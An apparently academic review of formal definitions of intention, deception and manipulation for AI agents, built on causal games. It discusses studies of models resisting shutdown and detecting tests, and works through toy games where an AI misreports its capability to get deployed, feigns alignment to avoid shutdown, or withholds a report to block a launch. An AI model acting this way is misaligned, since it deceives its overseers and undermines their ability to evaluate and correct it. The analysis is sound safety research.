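GPT-4 both wrote and answered the questions, which the researchers acknowledge is circular. The high scores are also hard to interpret, because suggesting a painkiller to someone who has just taken one is a poor answer whatever the model's goal. The questions may mostly test whether a model takes account of details in the prompt.

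### Tests of newer models

Researchers have since studied much more capable models, usually to find out why a model did something alarming. *Model Incrimination* starts from the point that worrying behaviour can come from confusion as well as bad intent, and provides six environments where researchers can practise distinguishing the two.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a test in which models had resisted shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers added to the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

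This is good evidence that the model did not value staying on for its own sake. But under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent also intends outcomes it wants only as a means. Their example is a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have intended to stay on in order to finish its task. An experimenter could test this by guaranteeing that the model would keep running and checking whether it then left the shutdown mechanism alone.

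Other cases depend on what the AI believes is happening. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises an investigation by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats a test as a puzzle that calls for unconventional solutions, or as a simulation without consequences. Such a system resembles Louis. If its subjective model contains no real victims, it does not intentionally harm anyone, even if the same actions would hurt people outside the test.

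*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the largest set of prompt experiments among these studies. It introduces a pipeline called CHIVE, in which an investigator model proposes edits to a prompt that might explain another model's behaviour. The pipeline samples 30 responses to each version of the prompt, which makes it harder to mistake random variation for a change of policy. The edits can be anything that might matter, such as renaming parameters, and need not guarantee an outcome. CHIVE can therefore find the causes of a behaviour without showing that any of them was a goal.

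The same researchers asked whether other models could predict an edit's effect by reading a transcript. Tools for reading the target model's internal activity did not improve the predictions, so for now these tools are a poor substitute for running the experiment. Anthropic reports that models trained on CHIVE's results got better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour.

Some recent studies use "intention" for something weaker. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models pairs of puzzles about complete and broken chains of links, and treats a tendency to err in one direction as "deceptive intention". But erring in one direction doesn't require intention, since a fuel gauge stuck at "full" does it too. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) is more careful. It predicts deceptive behaviour from a model's internal activity before the model acts, but it labels only the behaviour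 and does not claim to have found direct evidence of intent.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a test of intention for autonomous systems. The test scores a system's intention and agency in a recorded episode. If the system has too little agency, or its intention score falls between two thresholds, the method generates similar scenarios and tries again, up to a limit the user sets. The test can end without a verdict.

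*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system, so an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason the algorithm has its structure. This avoids having to work out what a language model believes. But the decision is now the choice of a design, so the relevant subjective model is the designers'. They may be as wrong about what their system will do as the controller was about its valve.

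## What if the agents disagree about which game they are playing?

The controller with the backwards valve was wrong about a machine, but an agent can also be wrong about what other agents see, want and believe. For example, a human might be testing whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, while the system thinks she is testing whether it is too dangerous to release. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives this example and extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents who disagree about which game they are playing.

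An ordinary causal game can't represent this disagreement because it has one graph and one set of probabilities, and assumes that both are common knowledge, meaning that every agent knows the game, knows that the others know it, and so on. At the pumping station, the system always reports "all clear" because it can work out how the operator will respond, which requires knowing her utility and how common she thinks faults are.

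### Common priors

Game theorists usually handle differences in belief with a common prior, a single probability distribution that every agent starts from and updates on what it has seen. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) points out that agents can then disagree only if they have observed different things. When the pumping station breaks down, the system is certain of the fault, while the operator still gives it a probability of 0.1. A common prior allows this because the system has seen its own condition and she has not. But it does not allow her to think that 10% of mornings bring a fault while the system, with no extra evidence, thinks that 60% do.

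Changing the utilities can force such a case into the standard form. Gal and Pfeffer cite a result by the economist Roger Myerson, who showed how to convert any finite game with inconsistent beliefs into one with consistent beliefs in this way. The operator who thinks the system is sound with probability 0.9, when the true figure is 0.4, expects a utility of 0.9 from leaving it on and 0.1 from switching it off. A modeller could give her the true figure and change her utilities from 1 each to 2.25 for leaving a sound system on and 1/6 for switching off a faulty one. Her expected utilities would then be the same as before, since 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 and 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1.

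The converted game predicts the same choice but gives the wrong reason for it. It describes an operator with a false belief as a well-informed one who cares 13.5 times as much about keeping a working system running as about stopping a faulty one. The two descriptions predict different behavior if somebody tells her the true figure, because the mistaken operator would start switching the system off and the well-informed one would keep leaving it on.

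### Networks of influence diagrams

Gal and Pfeffer represent false beliefs explicitly as beliefs. Their model is a network whose nodes, called blocks, are influence diagrams, each representing one mental model of the situation. In one example, Bob and Alice manage opposing baseball teams, and Alice must decide whether her runner should try to steal a base. Bob thinks the runner is slow, but he suspects that Alice thinks the runner is fast. In Bob's block, the runner is slow. A second block is identical except that the runner is fast. A chance node in Bob's block represents his belief that Alice is using the second block with probability 0.8 and his own with probability 0.2.

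Blocks can refer to each other in a loop, which represents endless reasoning of the form "I think that you think that I think". A block can also represent another agent's decision as a chance node with a fixed rule, which Gal and Pfeffer describe as treating that agent as an automaton.

The approach was tested on rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a simple predictor, based on past moves, expects Alice to play rock. If she does, Bob should play paper. If Alice expects paper, she should play scissors. If Bob expects that, he should play rock, and if Alice expects rock, she should play paper. Since there are only three moves, further levels of guessing repeat the same moves. A player who picks each move at random a third of the time will break even on average against any opponent, even a predictable one.

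Gal and Pfeffer's program tried to learn which level its opponent was playing at. It beat all ten leading programs from an earlier competition over ten matches of 3,000 rounds each. Gal and Pfeffer had limited those programs to the last 100 rounds of history and had stopped the competition's winner from switching to random play when it was losing. The result is good evidence that opponents differ in how deeply they reason and that a program can exploit this, but weaker evidence that their program was the best player.

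Foxabbott and colleagues write that networks of influence diagrams assume a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop that assumption in the baseball example. The confusion may come from the comparison with Bayesian games. Vonk and colleagues define these with one prior for all agents, while Gal and Pfeffer's definition gives each agent its own distribution over the other agents' types.

### The evaluation game

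In Foxabbott and colleagues' example, an AI system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system sees its capability and reports "high" or "low", and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The system and the human have different models of what happens next.

| | Human's model | AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capability and report | Report only |
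| Human's utility if she deploys | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| Human's utility if she does not deploy | 0 | 0 |
| AI's utility | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

The human's model is also the objective one. In it, she deploys the system exactly when its report is true, and the system's best response is to be honest.

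The AI, however, thinks she will deploy it if it reports "low" and reject it if it reports "high". Honest reporting would then earn it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, and always reporting "low" would earn it 1. The AI also has reason to think she would go along with this, because in its model, if every report is "low", she gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 on average by deploying it and 0 by rejecting it. So the AI always reports "low" and expects to be deployed every time.

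In reality, the human can see the capability. She deploys the system when "low" is true and rejects it when "low" is false, so the AI gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. It has the values of the two policies exactly the wrong way round:

| AI's policy | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.8 | 1 |
| Always report "low" | 1 | 0.8 |

The human is not fooled, so it remains open whether the AI has deceived anyone. The AI is also slow to find out that it is wrong, because nine times in ten its capability is low and everything happens as it predicted.

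This pair of policies is not an equilibrium of either game. In the human's model, the AI would do better by being honest, and in the AI's model, the human can't follow her policy because it depends on something she does not see. A modeller who looked for equilibria in either game would therefore not predict what actually happens.

### Models that contain beliefs about models

Foxabbott and colleagues represent both games at once using subjective MAIDs. A subjective MAID consists of a game and, for each agent in that game, a probability distribution over subjective MAIDs. An incomplete-information MAID consists of a set of agents and a set of subjective MAIDs, one of which the modeller marks as objective.

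The definition is circular on purpose. The evaluation game needs only two subjective MAIDs, which we can call the honesty test and the danger test:

- In the honesty test, the game is the human's. The human is certain of the honesty test and the AI is certain of the danger test.
- In the danger test, the game is the AI's. Both of them are certain of the danger test.

These two entries determine the agents' beliefs at every level. We can find what the AI thinks the human believes by starting at the honesty test, which is the objective model, and following the AI's belief to the danger test. In the danger test, the human is certain that they are playing the danger test, so the AI thinks she shares its view. To find what the human thinks the AI believes, we start at the honesty test again. Her belief leads back to the honesty test, and the AI's belief leads from there to the danger test, so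 she knows that the AI is mistaken.

Foxabbott and colleagues restrict these beliefs with a coherence condition. If *P* is an agent's distribution in some subjective MAID, then *P* must assign probability 1 to the subjective MAIDs in which that agent's distribution is also *P*. An agent can therefore be wrong about the world and about other agents' beliefs, but not about its own beliefs.

The agents don't need to have a common prior, and in the evaluation game they can't. The AI gives the honesty test zero probability in either model, so any prior that produced its beliefs must also give the test zero probability. A human who started from that prior could not have become certain of the honesty test.

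An agent can be uncertain which model is correct. Suppose the AI gives probability *r* to the honesty test and 1 − *r* to the danger test. It sees the same thing and has the same two options in both, so it can't choose a separate policy for each. When its capability is low, "low" is the best report either way. When its capability is high, reporting "low" earns −1 in the honesty test and 1 in the danger test, for an average of 1 − 2*r*, and reporting "high" earns an average of 2*r* − 1. The AI should therefore tell the truth once *r* exceeds one half. Someone who saw only its reports could not distinguish an AI that has never considered the honesty test from one that gives it a probability of 0.4.

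Foxabbott and colleagues also prove that their games are equivalent to a type of game economists already use, in which agents have beliefs about several possible game trees. Translating between the two forms preserves each agent's expected utility under its own beliefs, so equilibria in one form are equilibria in the other. A finite incomplete-information MAID therefore has a Nash equilibrium if its agents remember what they have seen and done.

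### What Nash equilibrium leaves open

These equilibria rule out very little. In an incomplete-information MAID, a policy has to cover every situation that appears in any of the models, including those an agent considers impossible. The human's policy must therefore specify what she would do in the danger test, where she sees only the report. Because she is certain that she is not in the danger test, nothing she does there affects her expected utility. Any behaviour there, even tossing a coin, is therefore a best response.

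The AI is certain that it is in the danger test, so it expects that coin toss to get it deployed half the time, whatever it reports. Always reporting "low" is therefore a best response for it too, and the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But the AI also believes that the human thinks she is in the danger test, where she would do better by deploying it every time. It therefore expects her to act irrationally, though the equilibrium gives it no reason to expect that.

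If the AI expects a coin toss, every policy is equally good. Every policy is therefore part of some Nash equilibrium of this game, including honest reports, constant "low" reports and reports that are always false.

### Finite hierarchies

Foxabbott and colleagues propose an alternative based on the idea that real agents think only a few levels deep. In a depth-0 model, one agent has a decision to make and every other agent has a fixed policy. In a depth-1 model, agents have beliefs about depth-0 models, and so on. The modeller finds a recursive best response by solving the lowest decisions first, replacing those agents' beliefs with the policies they would choose, and repeating this until every agent in the objective model has a policy.

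For the evaluation game, they use three levels:

1. The AI thinks that the human expects it to report truthfully. The human's best response to truthful reports, if she could see only the report, would be to deploy the AI when it reports "low".
2. The AI's best response to that policy is always to report "low".
3. The real human knows that the AI will do this. She sees its capability and deploys it only when the report is true.

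This gives the expected payoff of 1 and the actual payoff of 0.8 without letting the AI expect anyone to toss a coin.

The method also requires what Foxabbott and colleagues call open-mindedness. For every situation an agent might face, it must give some probability to a model in which that situation could arise. If the human could tell the AI "I can see that your capability is high" and then let it choose again, an AI that was certain of the danger test would have no belief to base its answer on.

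At the lowest level, the other parties have policies but no beliefs. Foxabbott and colleagues describe such a party as "a non-agent part of the environment that cannot adapt its policy". Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between an agent and a rock. In the evaluation game, the AI is an agent in the objective model and in its own model, but it thinks the human treats it as something more like a gauge. Agents can therefore disagree about which parties are agents, as well as about what those agents want.

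The fixed policy at the bottom has to come from somewhere, and the answer depends heavily on it. Here is what happens if the AI attributes other expectations to the human:

| What the AI thinks the human expects | When the AI thinks she will deploy it | AI's best response | Payoff it expects | Payoff it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | After "low" | Always "low" | 1 | 0.8 |
| False reports | After "high" | Always "high" | 1 | −0.8 |
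| Random reports | Always | Any policy | 1 | Between −1 and 1 |

Foxabbott and colleagues justify the first row by saying that honesty may be the default expectation. That is a reasonable psychological assumption, but it does not follow from the mathematics. They also claim that their solution is consistent with common knowledge of rationality. This is true of every choice the procedure computes, but not of the policy it starts from, because an AI whose goal is to be deployed has no reason to be honest in the danger test.

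The starting assumption matters more when high capability is more likely. If its probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a human who expected true reports would still deploy after "low", so the AI would still expect a payoff of 1. But if the danger test were common knowledge, she would realise that she could learn nothing from "low". Her expected payoff from deploying would then be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8, so she would never deploy, and the AI could expect only −1. The two ways of solving the game give the same result in the original example because 0.1 is below 1/6, the probability at which deploying stops being worthwhile.

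### Whose game is the true one?

So far, the human has been right and the AI wrong because the modeller marked the human's model as objective. Foxabbott and colleagues note in a footnote that we can also read the "ground-truth" game as the outside modeller's beliefs. On that reading, 0.8 is only what the modeller expects the AI to get, and the human's beliefs are correct if they match the modeller's, which they always will if the human is a tester who wrote down the game herself.

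Suppose an auditor then finds that the screen showing the system's capability just repeats the system's own report. The AI always reports "low", the screen always shows "low", and the human deploys the AI every time. In the auditor's model, the AI gets the payoff of 1 that it expected. The human expects 0.9, because she thinks she will catch every false report, but she gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. Neither the AI's beliefs nor hers have changed, but the auditor would say that she is the one who has misjudged her payoff.

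Gal and Pfeffer criticise games of awareness, an earlier type of model, for requiring an analyst whose description counts as reality. Their own networks can include an analyst but don't need one, so they can describe a situation in which nobody knows the truth. Without a model that we treat as reality, however, we could still calculate what each agent expects but could not call any of them mistaken, because we would have nothing to compare their expectations with. It is therefore safer to keep the objective model and say whose it is.

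### Do AI systems know which game they are in?

An agent in the AI's position can reason perfectly and still lose because it has solved the wrong problem. In *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, Gurney (2026) calls the missing skill game frame recognition, the ability to identify the strategic structure of an interaction. His causal model covers when an agent should try to work out what an opponent is thinking, since this takes effort and can backfire.

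In the model, an agent is under more pressure to think about its opponent's mind when the two sides' information differs more, when a solution is harder to calculate directly, and when it estimates the opponent's sophistication to be further from its own. If the total pressure passes a threshold, the agent forms a view of what the opponent is thinking, then accepts or rejects it. It stops adding levels when it runs out of capacity or when another level would take more effort than the likely gain justifies. This offers a reason for choosing one depth of hierarchy over another, a choice Foxabbott and colleagues leave to the modeller.

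Gurney separates whether a solution exists from whether the agent thinks one exists. That distinction fits the evaluation game well, because the AI thinks it has a simple solution and so is under less pressure to ask what the human is really doing. But he combines reasoning depth and frame recognition in a single number because he assumes they tend to rise together in artificial agents, whereas the AI in the evaluation game reasons deeply without recognizing the frame at all. Gurney's model is also untested. He leaves the form of several equations open and plans to run simulations next.

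There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether AI models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models up to five questions about where each one came from. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each family of closed models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

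The models partly detect style. All the models that Li and colleagues compared rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, and the identity of the writer explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's actual traffic. The method also depends on the models answering honestly.

The AI in the evaluation game would do well on this benchmark, because it knows it is in a test. But it is mistaken about what the tester can see and what she wants to find out, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether models understand these things. Their results are some evidence that a capable model will not confuse a test with real use, but they don't show that it will understand the test as the tester does.

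The tester has the opposite problem of finding out what the model believes. A common method is to read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, warn that this gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. They cite results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

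The human in the evaluation game knows exactly what the AI believes, but she doesn't need to. She can see its capability, so her best policy is to deploy it only after a true report, whatever it believes. If a tester has only the report, "low" might come from a weak system or from a strong one that thinks she wants to hear "low". How much weight she should give the report then depends on which game she thinks the system is playing.

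## What does the definition of deception assume about the deceiver and the target?

When the AI in the evaluation game has high capability and reports "low", it is trying to fool a human who can see the truth. Whether this is deception depends on what the definition requires of each of them. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition with three conditions. An agent deceives a target about a proposition if:

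- the agent intentionally causes the target's decision (the intention condition)
- the target falsely believes the proposition (the false-belief condition)
- the agent does not believe the proposition (the non-belief condition).

### Where the conditions come from

Sahbane and colleagues start from the philosophical literature on lying, as surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief, and knows or believes that it is false. Thomas Carson argued that the deceiver only needs to lack the belief himself. For example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her on Carson's definition but not on the traditional one.

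Following Carson, the definition requires that the deceiver not believe the falsehood it spreads, but does not require it to believe that the claim is false. The stronger requirement would exclude the bluffing signaller in the war game, which has no belief about its own type under the behavioural definition of belief.

Most philosophers think that deceiving someone requires success, while a lie that fails is still a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. The prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade is. The false-belief condition gives the same result, because the interrogators' belief is true.

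Deception also does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who packs a bag as if going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. In another example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that he has been ill for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. The causal definition covers cases like these because the deceiver's decision can be any kind of act, such as the signaller in the war game deceiving by defending, without saying anything.

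The causal definition requires the deceiver to intend the target's decision, whereas the philosophical definitions require the deceiver to intend the target's false belief.

### The intention condition in the war game

A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it cares more about not being attacked. Its payoffs are:

| Weak signaller's action | Target does not attack | Target attacks |
|---|---|---|
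| Retreat | 3 | 1 |
| Defend | 2 | 0 |

If the target were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and would have no reason to bluff.

Sahbane and colleagues compare always defending with the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. If the target were guaranteed not to attack, the signaller would switch to the honest policy, so it intends to cause the target not to attack.

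Under Ward and colleagues' fuller definition of intention, it also matters when the guarantee is needed. A guarantee that applied only when the signaller was strong would change nothing, since the target already spares a strong signaller that follows the honest policy. If the guarantee applied only when the signaller was weak, it would raise the honest policy's average from 2.8 to 3, above the 2.9 from always defending. Relative to the honest policy, then, the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back only when the signaller is weak, which is also the only time the target's belief is false.

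This helps with the signaller whose faulty sensor shows "strong" when the signaller is weak. That signaller meets the non-belief condition, although it is not bluffing in any ordinary sense. But an honest signaller with the same sensor reading would also have defended, and the target would have spared it too. The signaller therefore did not intentionally cause the target's decision on that occasion, and under the intention condition it correctly does not count as deceptive. This works only if the modeller includes the sensor as a separate variable.

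### Who has to be an agent, and whose model decides

Sahbane and colleagues use one model for all three conditions, which works when both agents know the game, but the conditions need different models when the agents disagree about it. Their paper does not specify which model each condition needs in that case, so the table gives the most natural reading of the definitions.

| Condition | Who must be an agent | Whose model decides |
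|---|---|---|
| Intention | The deceiver | The deceiver's |
| False belief | The target | The modeller's, which must include how the target would really respond |
| Non-belief | Nobody | The modeller's, which must include how the deceiver would really respond |

The intention condition belongs in the deceiver's subjective model because it depends on what the deceiver expects its options to lead to. The false-belief condition has to use the objective model, because whether the target is mistaken doesn't depend on what the deceiver thinks. The target must be an agent in the objective model, since the behavioural test depends on what policy the target would choose if it observed the truth.

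The non-belief condition is easy to meet. A stuck fuel gauge meets it, because a gauge has no beliefs. The gauge fails the intention condition, however, so it does not count as a deceiver.

### The evaluation game, judged twice

Foxabbott and colleagues do not discuss whether the AI deceives the human, but we can apply the three conditions to their game. Suppose the AI's capability is high and it reports "low", as it always does. The proposition is that its capability is low.

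In the AI's own model, all three conditions hold. The human sees only the report and deploys the AI, as she would if she had observed low capability. She would have rejected it if she had observed high capability, so she falsely believes that its capability is low. The AI would report "low" whatever its capability, so it does not believe that its capability is low. It also intends to be deployed, because if deployment were guaranteed, it would do as well by reporting honestly as by always reporting "low".

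In the objective model, the human sees that the AI has high capability and rejects it. She would have deployed it if she had observed low capability, so she correctly believes that its capability is high. The false-belief condition fails, so there is no deception.

If the modeller also used the objective model for the intention condition, the AI would not even count as having a bad intention, because honesty is already the better policy in that model. A would-be deceiver would look like an agent that had picked a bad policy for no reason. The definition failed to identify the intention of the controller with the backwards valve in the same way.

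The verdict changes again if the auditor is right that the human's screen only repeats the AI's report. The human then sees "low" twice and deploys the AI, but she would have rejected it if she had seen its real capability.

| | AI's model | Human's model | Auditor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's decision | Deploy | Reject | Deploy |
| Her belief about capability | Low (false) | High (true) | Low (false) |
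| Is she deceived? | Yes | No | Yes |

The last "yes" depends on judging the AI's intention in the AI's own model. In the auditor's model, the human would have deployed an honest AI too, because the screen would have matched its report. The lie gave her a false belief but did not change what she did.

### Attempted deception

It seems natural to say that the AI in the objective model attempted to deceive the human and failed. The three conditions don't include a term for attempted deception, but the existing definitions are enough to define it. An agent attempts to deceive a target if all three conditions hold in the agent's own model. The attempt succeeds if the target actually ends up with the false belief.

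Under this proposal, the AI attempts to deceive the human whichever model is objective, and it succeeds in the auditor's model but not in the human's. Sartre's prisoner also attempts to deceive his interrogators, because in his own model they are about to search the wrong place.

The proposal fits how Ward and colleagues think about intention. They adopt a list of requirements from Hal Ashton, who studies definitions of intent for algorithms. One requirement is that intent should not depend on success, and they argue their definition meets it because it uses the agent's subjective model.

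Another of Ashton's requirements is that an agent can intend a result it thinks unlikely. This matters if the AI is unsure which game it is playing. If it assigns a probability of 0.4 to the human being able to see its capability, it still reports "low" when its capability is high. The three conditions hold in only one of the two games it considers possible. On Ashton's principle, the report should still count as an attempt to deceive, just as a burglar who thinks a safe may be empty is still attempting theft.

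Attempted deception is harder to detect than successful deception, because an outsider has to know what the AI thinks will happen. An experimenter could tell the AI that it will be deployed whatever it reports, and see whether it becomes honest. If it does, that is evidence that it had been lying to get deployed. If it keeps reporting "low", it may still have been lying to get deployed, because it has no reason to change its report once deployment is certain.

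### A deceiver that sees its target as a mechanism

A deceiver needs to intend only the target's decision, so it doesn't have to think of the target as having beliefs. In Ward and colleagues' recommender example, the user is not an agent in the model. Whether the user watches is a chance node with a fixed response to each kind of content, but the recommender can still intentionally cause the user to watch.

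A deceiver could treat its target in the same way. Suppose the pumping station's system has learned only that a shutdown tends to follow the word "fault" but not "all clear". Its model doesn't represent the operator or anyone's beliefs. It can still report "all clear" to stay on, and the operator can still form a false belief as a result, so all three conditions hold.

This system would not be a deceiver on the traditional definition, because it cannot intend to cause a belief if nothing in its model has beliefs. That difference might matter to someone deciding how much to blame a system. The causal definition seems better for safety, because the operator makes the same mistake whether or not the system has a theory about her mind. Under the causal definition, a developer also could not show that a system is incapable of deception by showing that it has no concept of belief.

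On both the traditional and the causal definitions, deception requires a target that can actually have beliefs, whereas lying depends on what the speaker thinks the listener is. According to the encyclopedia's account of the traditional definition, you can lie to a wax dummy that you mistake for a person, but not to something that you believe is a robot.

### Can anyone deceive a classifier?

People often talk about fooling spam filters and other automated systems. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) mentions bots that deceive content-ranking algorithms, and lists adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make an AI system go wrong, among the ways of deceiving AI systems. Only some of these cases meet the definition's three conditions for deception.

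If a spam filter with fixed weights lets through an advertisement disguised as an invoice, the spammer has not deceived it. Like the stuck fuel gauge, the filter has no policy to choose and so no behavioural belief.

Now suppose that the filter's owners retrain it every week to give as many correct verdicts as possible. The filter and its training process together adapt to changes, so on Kenton and colleagues' account they form an agent. If this agent could observe which messages were spam, it would learn to block them and let the rest through. It lets the disguised advertisement through, as it would if it had observed that the message was genuine, so it falsely believes that the message is genuine. The game has the same structure as the war game, with the spammer as a weak signaller and the senders of real invoices as strong ones.

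It may seem odd that weekly retraining of the filter could determine whether the spammer is a deceiver, when the message and the filter's verdict are the same either way. One reply is that the target is the person who receives the message, rather than the fixed filter. According to the encyclopedia, a person can lie to other people through a machine, for instance by giving false answers to a bank's cash machine. Similarly, if someone opens the disguised advertisement expecting an invoice, the spammer has deceived that person, whether or not the filter was deceived.

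If software acts on the spam filter's verdict and nobody reads the message, the modeller could treat the filter's owners as the target, because they would have set it up differently if they had known what the spammer was sending. The decision in the intention condition is then the owners' choice of filter. They made that choice before the message arrived, so the spammer did not cause it. The case therefore does not count as deception under the three conditions, even though the spammer got past a system that somebody was relying on.

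### Deception without belief or intention

Some researchers prefer to define deception without mental terms. Ward and colleagues cite a study of lying by language models that leaves out intention because it is not clearly defined for these systems. They also cite Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher who warns against loosely describing AI systems using words like "believes" and "intends". They reply that a behavioural definition lets experimenters test such descriptions. This reply is weaker for systems with mistaken models, because the behavioural test of intention can be badly wrong about them.

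The encyclopedia includes some older definitions that do not require intention. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that people can deceive unintentionally. Another writer defined lying as behaviour whose function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. Many philosophers reply that accidentally causing a false belief counts as misleading someone, not deceiving them.

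In their 2022 paper on deception in games, Ward and colleagues define deception mathematically, without referring to belief or intention. In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with a human's preferences or not, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help people, and the human then chooses whether to shut it down. An aligned AI gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and the reverse is true for an unaligned AI. Either kind gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. The human gains 1 if she leaves an aligned AI on or shuts down an unaligned one, and otherwise loses 1.

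Suppose the human shuts the AI down exactly when it does not help. An unaligned AI gets −9 if it acts on its preferences and 9 if it pretends to be aligned. In equilibrium, then, the AI always helps and the human never shuts it down. Their definition says that the AI has an incentive to deceive the human about its type, for three reasons:

1. The AI influences the human's decision. If it followed the worse policy of helping only when aligned, she would shut it down half the time.
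2. It does so only by affecting what she can tell about its type. If she could observe the type directly, she would ignore what the AI did.
3. She acts differently from how she would if she could observe the type.

Ward and colleagues prove that nobody has an incentive to deceive a target about something the target can observe. This fits the objective version of the evaluation game, where the human sees the AI's capability. They also prove that if the signaller affects the target's utility only by influencing the target's decisions, the target does best when the signaller is truthful. So the definition can explain why deception is bad for its target without referring to the target's mind.

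The 2022 definition counts some side effects as deception. In one example, an AI predicts whether a diamond is in a vault, and earns a reward only for giving the location in coordinates too precise for a human to understand. The human learns nothing and has to guess. The AI has an incentive to deceive her under this definition, because a plain answer would have changed her guess. It does not deceive her under the three conditions, because its reward does not depend on her guess and so it does not intend to influence her. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broad and suggest that later work could separate intentional deception from side effects, which the intention condition does.

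In another example, the two definitions agree, but many philosophers would dispute the result. An AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent a launch, and it can deliver or withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming. If the chance of an attack is 30%, she will not launch without the report, so the AI always gets its best payoff of 1 by withholding it. If the AI delivered the report, she would launch 30% of the time and the AI's average payoff would be 0.4.

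If the report warns of an attack, the AI has an incentive to deceive her under the 2022 definition, and it also meets all three later conditions. It withholds the report to stop her from launching. She behaves as if she had observed that no attack was coming, and would have launched if she had read the report. The AI would have had no reason to act differently if it had known whether an attack was coming, so it has no belief about this. But some philosophers would say that the AI has kept her ignorant, not deceived her. She may think an attack is quite possible but not likely enough to justify a launch. The behavioural test treats acting on a reasonable guess as believing that the guess is true.

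The 2022 definition leaves out belief and intention, but it still requires deciding who the agents are, because it relies on decision nodes, utilities and best responses for both the deceiver and the target. It also assumes that everyone knows the game, so it cannot describe an AI that tries to deceive someone because it has misjudged what she can see. Finally, it describes an incentive in a game rather than an event on a particular occasion. In the war game, it identifies an incentive to deceive but does not distinguish the times when the signaller is weak from the times when it is strong.

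### Does the definition connect the deceiver to the belief?

The three conditions do not require the deceiver to cause the target's false belief. Suppose a shopkeeper knows the day will stay dry. A customer wrongly expects rain, but will not buy an umbrella at full price whatever the weather. He offers her his usual discount, and she buys one. He intended the sale, she falsely believes it will rain, and he does not believe it, so all three conditions hold even though the discount gave her no information about the weather.

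Many philosophers would exclude this case because they think a deceiver must produce the evidence on which the false belief rests. The definition could instead require that the target would not have held the belief if the deceiver had acted differently. But this fails if belief is defined by behaviour. Without the discount, the customer would not have bought an umbrella whether she had observed rain or sunshine, so under a behavioural definition she has no belief about rain. The discount therefore appears to have caused her belief, when it only gave her a reason to act on it.

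The second step of the 2022 definition works better. If the customer could see what the weather would be, the discount would still persuade her to buy on rainy days. The discount therefore doesn't work only by affecting what she can tell about the weather, so this step doesn't count it as deception. Adding the step to the three conditions would correctly exclude the umbrella discount. But it would also excuse a shopkeeper whose sign said "Storm coming, umbrellas half price", because the half-price offer would still influence a customer who knew the weather. Ward and colleagues recognise this problem and say it is unclear how to separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

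The intention condition can also miss ordinary lies. The encyclopedia describes a man who tells his wife that her new dress looks good, although he thinks it is ugly. If he wants only to please her, and doesn't mind whether she wears it, he does not intend to cause her to make any decision. By the causal definition, he has not deceived her, even if she wears the dress because she believes him.

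## Does a definition of manipulation treat the person as an agent?

An AI system can steer someone without lying to her. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of telling a friend about real, recent plane crashes because you don't want her to board a plane. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because manipulation does not have to produce a false belief.

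The behavioural test of belief makes this distinction less clear. The friend stays at home, as she would if she had observed that her flight would crash. She would have boarded if she had observed that it would land safely. By that test, she falsely believes that the plane will crash, so the three conditions for deception can hold even though every story was true.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

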